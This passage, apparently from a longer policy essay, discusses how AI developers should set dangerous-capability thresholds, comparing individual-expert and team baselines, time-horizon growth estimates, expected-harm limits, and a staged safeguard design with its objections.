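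Replacing an individual baseline with a team baseline also removes an earlier warning. Anthropic dropped its threshold for automating an entry-level researcher, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. If a model had crossed it, the company would have had to develop a case for how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Anthropic no longer commits to producing one, even for a model that crosses the higher threshold, although it recommends that the whole industry make a "strong argument" at that point.

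Even a perfectly measured team baseline can be too high for attackers who have to stay hidden, since recruiting a team may expose them.

### How much later is a team threshold?

The delay depends on how much more a team can do than an individual and on how quickly models improve. METR measures progress by the time horizon, the length of task that a model succeeds at 50% of the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, evaluators estimate how long a human expert would take on each task, then fit a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time.

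A team of five experts might handle tasks four times as long as one expert can, if they divide up the work and lose a fifth of their time to coordination. If one expert can do 40 hours of work in a week, the team could do 160. The individual threshold would then be a time horizon of 40 hours and the team threshold 160 hours, which is two doublings longer. At the 3.6 months per doubling that Kinniment and colleagues found in November 2026, models would cross the team threshold about seven months after the individual one.

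If a team can handle tasks k times as long as an individual can, and the time horizon doubles every d months, the delay is

d × log₂(k).

| Team's advantage | Delay if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months | Delay if it doubles every 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as long | 3.6 months | 6 months |
| Four times as long | 7.2 months | 12 months |
| Ten times as long | 12 months | 20 months |

The slower rate is roughly the rate from 2019 to 2025, when time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Faster progress leaves a company less time to prepare between the two thresholds.

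If the trend continued from the 27 hours reached in November, models would reach 40 hours around the end of January 2027 and 160 hours around the end of August. These dates only illustrate the calculation and aren't forecasts of danger, because the team's advantage and the rate of progress are both uncertain.

The factor of four is an assumption that nobody has measured. The factor may be close to one, and the delay close to zero, on a riddle that the team's best member could solve alone. If a project requires five professions, an individual might never finish it, so no multiple of their time describes the team's advantage.

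The trend comes largely from software tasks. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. The delay for biology could therefore be much longer than seven months.

Time horizons are also hard to measure precisely. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that none of its roughly 230 tasks at the time was longer than 30 hours. The choice of tasks often created uncertainty of a factor of two in each direction. That is one doubling, so the estimated date a model crosses a threshold could be wrong by 3.6 months either way, a range as wide as the delay itself. For Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra gives an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the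 individual threshold had been 10 hours and the team threshold 40, evaluators could not have told whether the model was below both, between them or above both. METR has since added longer tasks, which should help.

The same proportional increase in human time can also make a task slightly harder or much harder for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty therefore rose much less from 3 to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If a team's advantage over an individual fell entirely within a range where difficulty barely changes, a model might pass both at almost the same time.

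Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues more broadly that models manage much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks suggest, using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, extrapolations of METR's trend gave horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap of this kind would postpone both thresholds equally, so the delay between them would not change. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. If horizons in real work double only every eight months, the delay in the example would be 16 months.

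### Setting thresholds by expected harm

A fourth position defines thresholds by the probability and severity of harm, which avoids the choice between experts and teams. *Responsible Scaling*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's 2024 comparison of company policies with government guidance, gives possible limits from a 0.01% chance of harm per year down to 0.00000001%. A company would estimate the risk before counting its safeguards, and a model above the limit would need stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind takes a similar approach in its misuse thresholds.

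This approach measures what people care about. A society could apply one limit to weapons, cyberattacks and automated research, and the limit would stay the same when experts start using AI or tests become too easy. The approach would also count both a model that slightly helps a million people and one that greatly helps ten, whereas a comparison with an expert may miss the first.

These probabilities are hard to use because estimates of them differ so much. When forecasters estimated the annual risk of a large outbreak caused by people, the middle half of their answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%. A limit of 0.01% falls inside that range, so some forecasters would place the risk below the limit and others at 100 times the limit. Those estimates covered every human cause of an outbreak, and the share that one model adds is even harder to estimate. Schuett and colleagues found that experts agreed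 that reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking (average score 1.23) and that companies may downplay risks to stay below a limit (1.44). On whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically block a model's release, the average was exactly 0.

A company can still use expected harm to choose its human baseline in advance. It would estimate how much damage a threat could cause and which people could cause it with a model's help, then set a capability threshold that evaluators can test. The surveyed experts mildly supported using risk thresholds in this way (0.56). Those from private companies were neutral on average (−0.08) about a related statement, that capability thresholds should mark the point where risk becomes unacceptable, while the others tended to agree (0.70).

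### Which baseline for which threat?

The right baseline depends on what the attacker or the company would otherwise need from people.

| Threat | Most suitable baseline | Reason | More likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known weapons, made by people with basic training | Typical expert, followed by an uplift trial | These people lack ordinary expertise | Too early |
| Novel weapons, made by a well-resourced team | An expert in the missing role, who may be a top expert | The team can supply the other skills | Too late, if many small barriers matter more than one specialist |
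| Weapons work that a model does without people | Interacting team | The model has to complete every stage | Too late |
| Routine attacks on poorly defended computers | Typical professional hacker | One person can already carry them out | Too early |
| Attacks on infrastructure | Professional team, or the target's defences | Teams already carry out many of these attacks | Too late |
| Automated AI research | Interacting team, then the company's rate of progress | No single researcher determines the pace | Too late |

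Aum Shinrikyo's case suggests that the role a weapons team is missing doesn't always require a world-leading specialist. Before testing any model, companies could ask weapons experts which roles a team would struggle to fill and how skilled a person each role requires.

### A staged design

A company can use different baselines for different decisions. It can study a model more closely once it matches an individual expert and reserve its strictest safeguards for a model that matches a team.

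| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| The model matches the typical expert on a test of the relevant skills | Start an uplift trial or team exercise with a fixed end date, and prepare stronger safeguards |
| The model can fill a missing role, or a trial finds as much uplift as the company specified in advance | Apply safeguards against individuals and small teams |
| The model matches an interacting team on a whole project | Apply the strictest safeguards, including protection against well-resourced attackers |

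Anthropic has used part of this design before. In October 2024, it turned its old threshold for autonomous replication into a "checkpoint". A model that reached the checkpoint would not automatically need stronger safeguards, but Anthropic would evaluate it further and speed up its preparations. In its current policy, Anthropic also suggests that it might be sensible to set earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds for automated research, with less demanding safeguards.

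Pistillo proposes something similar for the whole industry. Standards bodies would agree on a list of "precursory capabilities", the component skills a model needs before it can do something dangerous, and companies would use these instead of their own differently worded thresholds. In a weapons project, evaluators could track each known bottleneck separately, for example by recording how often an expert has to correct the model at that step. They would then have evidence to act on before anyone could show that the model can complete the whole project.

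A simple calculation shows why studying the model is a good response to an early warning. In an earlier example, a model that passed an easy test had a 14% chance of being dangerous. Suppose that unnecessary safeguards cost $10 million a month, that leaving a dangerous model without safeguards costs an average of $50 million a month, and that a $10 million study would reliably show whether the model is dangerous.

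| Choice | Expected cost over a year |
|---|---|
| No safeguards | $84 million |
| Safeguards from the start | $103 million |
| A two-month study, then the right choice | $24 million |
| An eight-month study, then the right choice | $66 million |

Even if it takes eight months, the study is the cheapest choice, though a real study would sometimes give the wrong answer. But if the danger were ten times as costly, two months without safeguards would cost $140 million on average. In that case, the company should apply safeguards at once, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4, and remove them if the study finds that the model is harmless. For the most severe threats, a model that matches the typical expert should therefore get temporary safeguards as well as further study.

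### Objections to staging

Models have already passed many individual baselines, so new models will keep triggering the first stage. In virology, a company that followed the design would now be studying every new model. That is reasonable for known weapons, where models have outperformed typical experts for years, but the company should go straight to uplift trials instead of paying for more comparisons with individuals. The first stage is more useful in fields where models are still below the typical expert.

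A study may also take longer than the gap between the stages. The Active Site trial took about eight months from its first laboratory sessions to publication, longer than the seven-month delay in the example. A company could start recruiting participants when a model reaches half the typical expert's score. It could also treat an unfinished trial as a positive result once the deadline has passed, so that it couldn't avoid safeguards by running a slow study.

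The seven months are also an average, and models improve in jumps. Cotra reports that the measured time horizon rose from about 5 hours with Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours with Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. A slightly larger jump would cover the whole factor of four, so a single release could take a company's models from below the individual baseline to above the team baseline. A better method of coordinating agents could do the same without a new model. Companies therefore need the strictest safeguards ready before they think they need them, though how early is unclear. Anthropic's first policy included a sixfold safety buffer, but the company removed it in 2024 because the science of evaluation was too immature to justify a precise figure.

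A model that can't match an expert team can still make some attackers dangerous. The second row of the design therefore lets evidence of uplift trigger safeguards even if the model falls short of every human baseline. This part of the design depends on uplift trials, but few of them have tested the teams or skilled people who matter most.

Expensive safeguards also give a company a reason not to admit that it needs them. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic made this argument against its own earlier policy, under which reaching a higher threshold could bring very costly measures or even a pause in development. Staging makes it easier for a company to admit that it has reached the first stage, but leaves the same incentive at the last. The surveyed experts were very concerned about conflicts of interest in setting thresholds (1.54), and they wanted accredited outside organisations to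 verify whether a model has exceeded one (1.28). Verification would be easiest at the first stage, where outsiders can repeat the test, and hardest at the last, where they depend on the company's data.

A company can also remove an early stage when a model is about to reach it, as Anthropic did with its threshold for entry-level researchers. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the change, but a staged design can't give a reliable warning if the company can rewrite it at that moment. One remedy would be to apply any change only to models whose training begins after the company announces it.

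Open-weight models fit the design least well. A developer can add safeguards after a study if it provides the model through its own service, but not if it has published the weights, so the study of an open-weight model has to come before release. The developer should also consider what people will be able to do with the model for years afterwards as tools and coordination methods improve. That could justify a lower baseline than for other models. Schuett and colleagues found that people from private companies tended to oppose separate thresholds for open models (−0.42), while everyone else tended to favour them (0.52).
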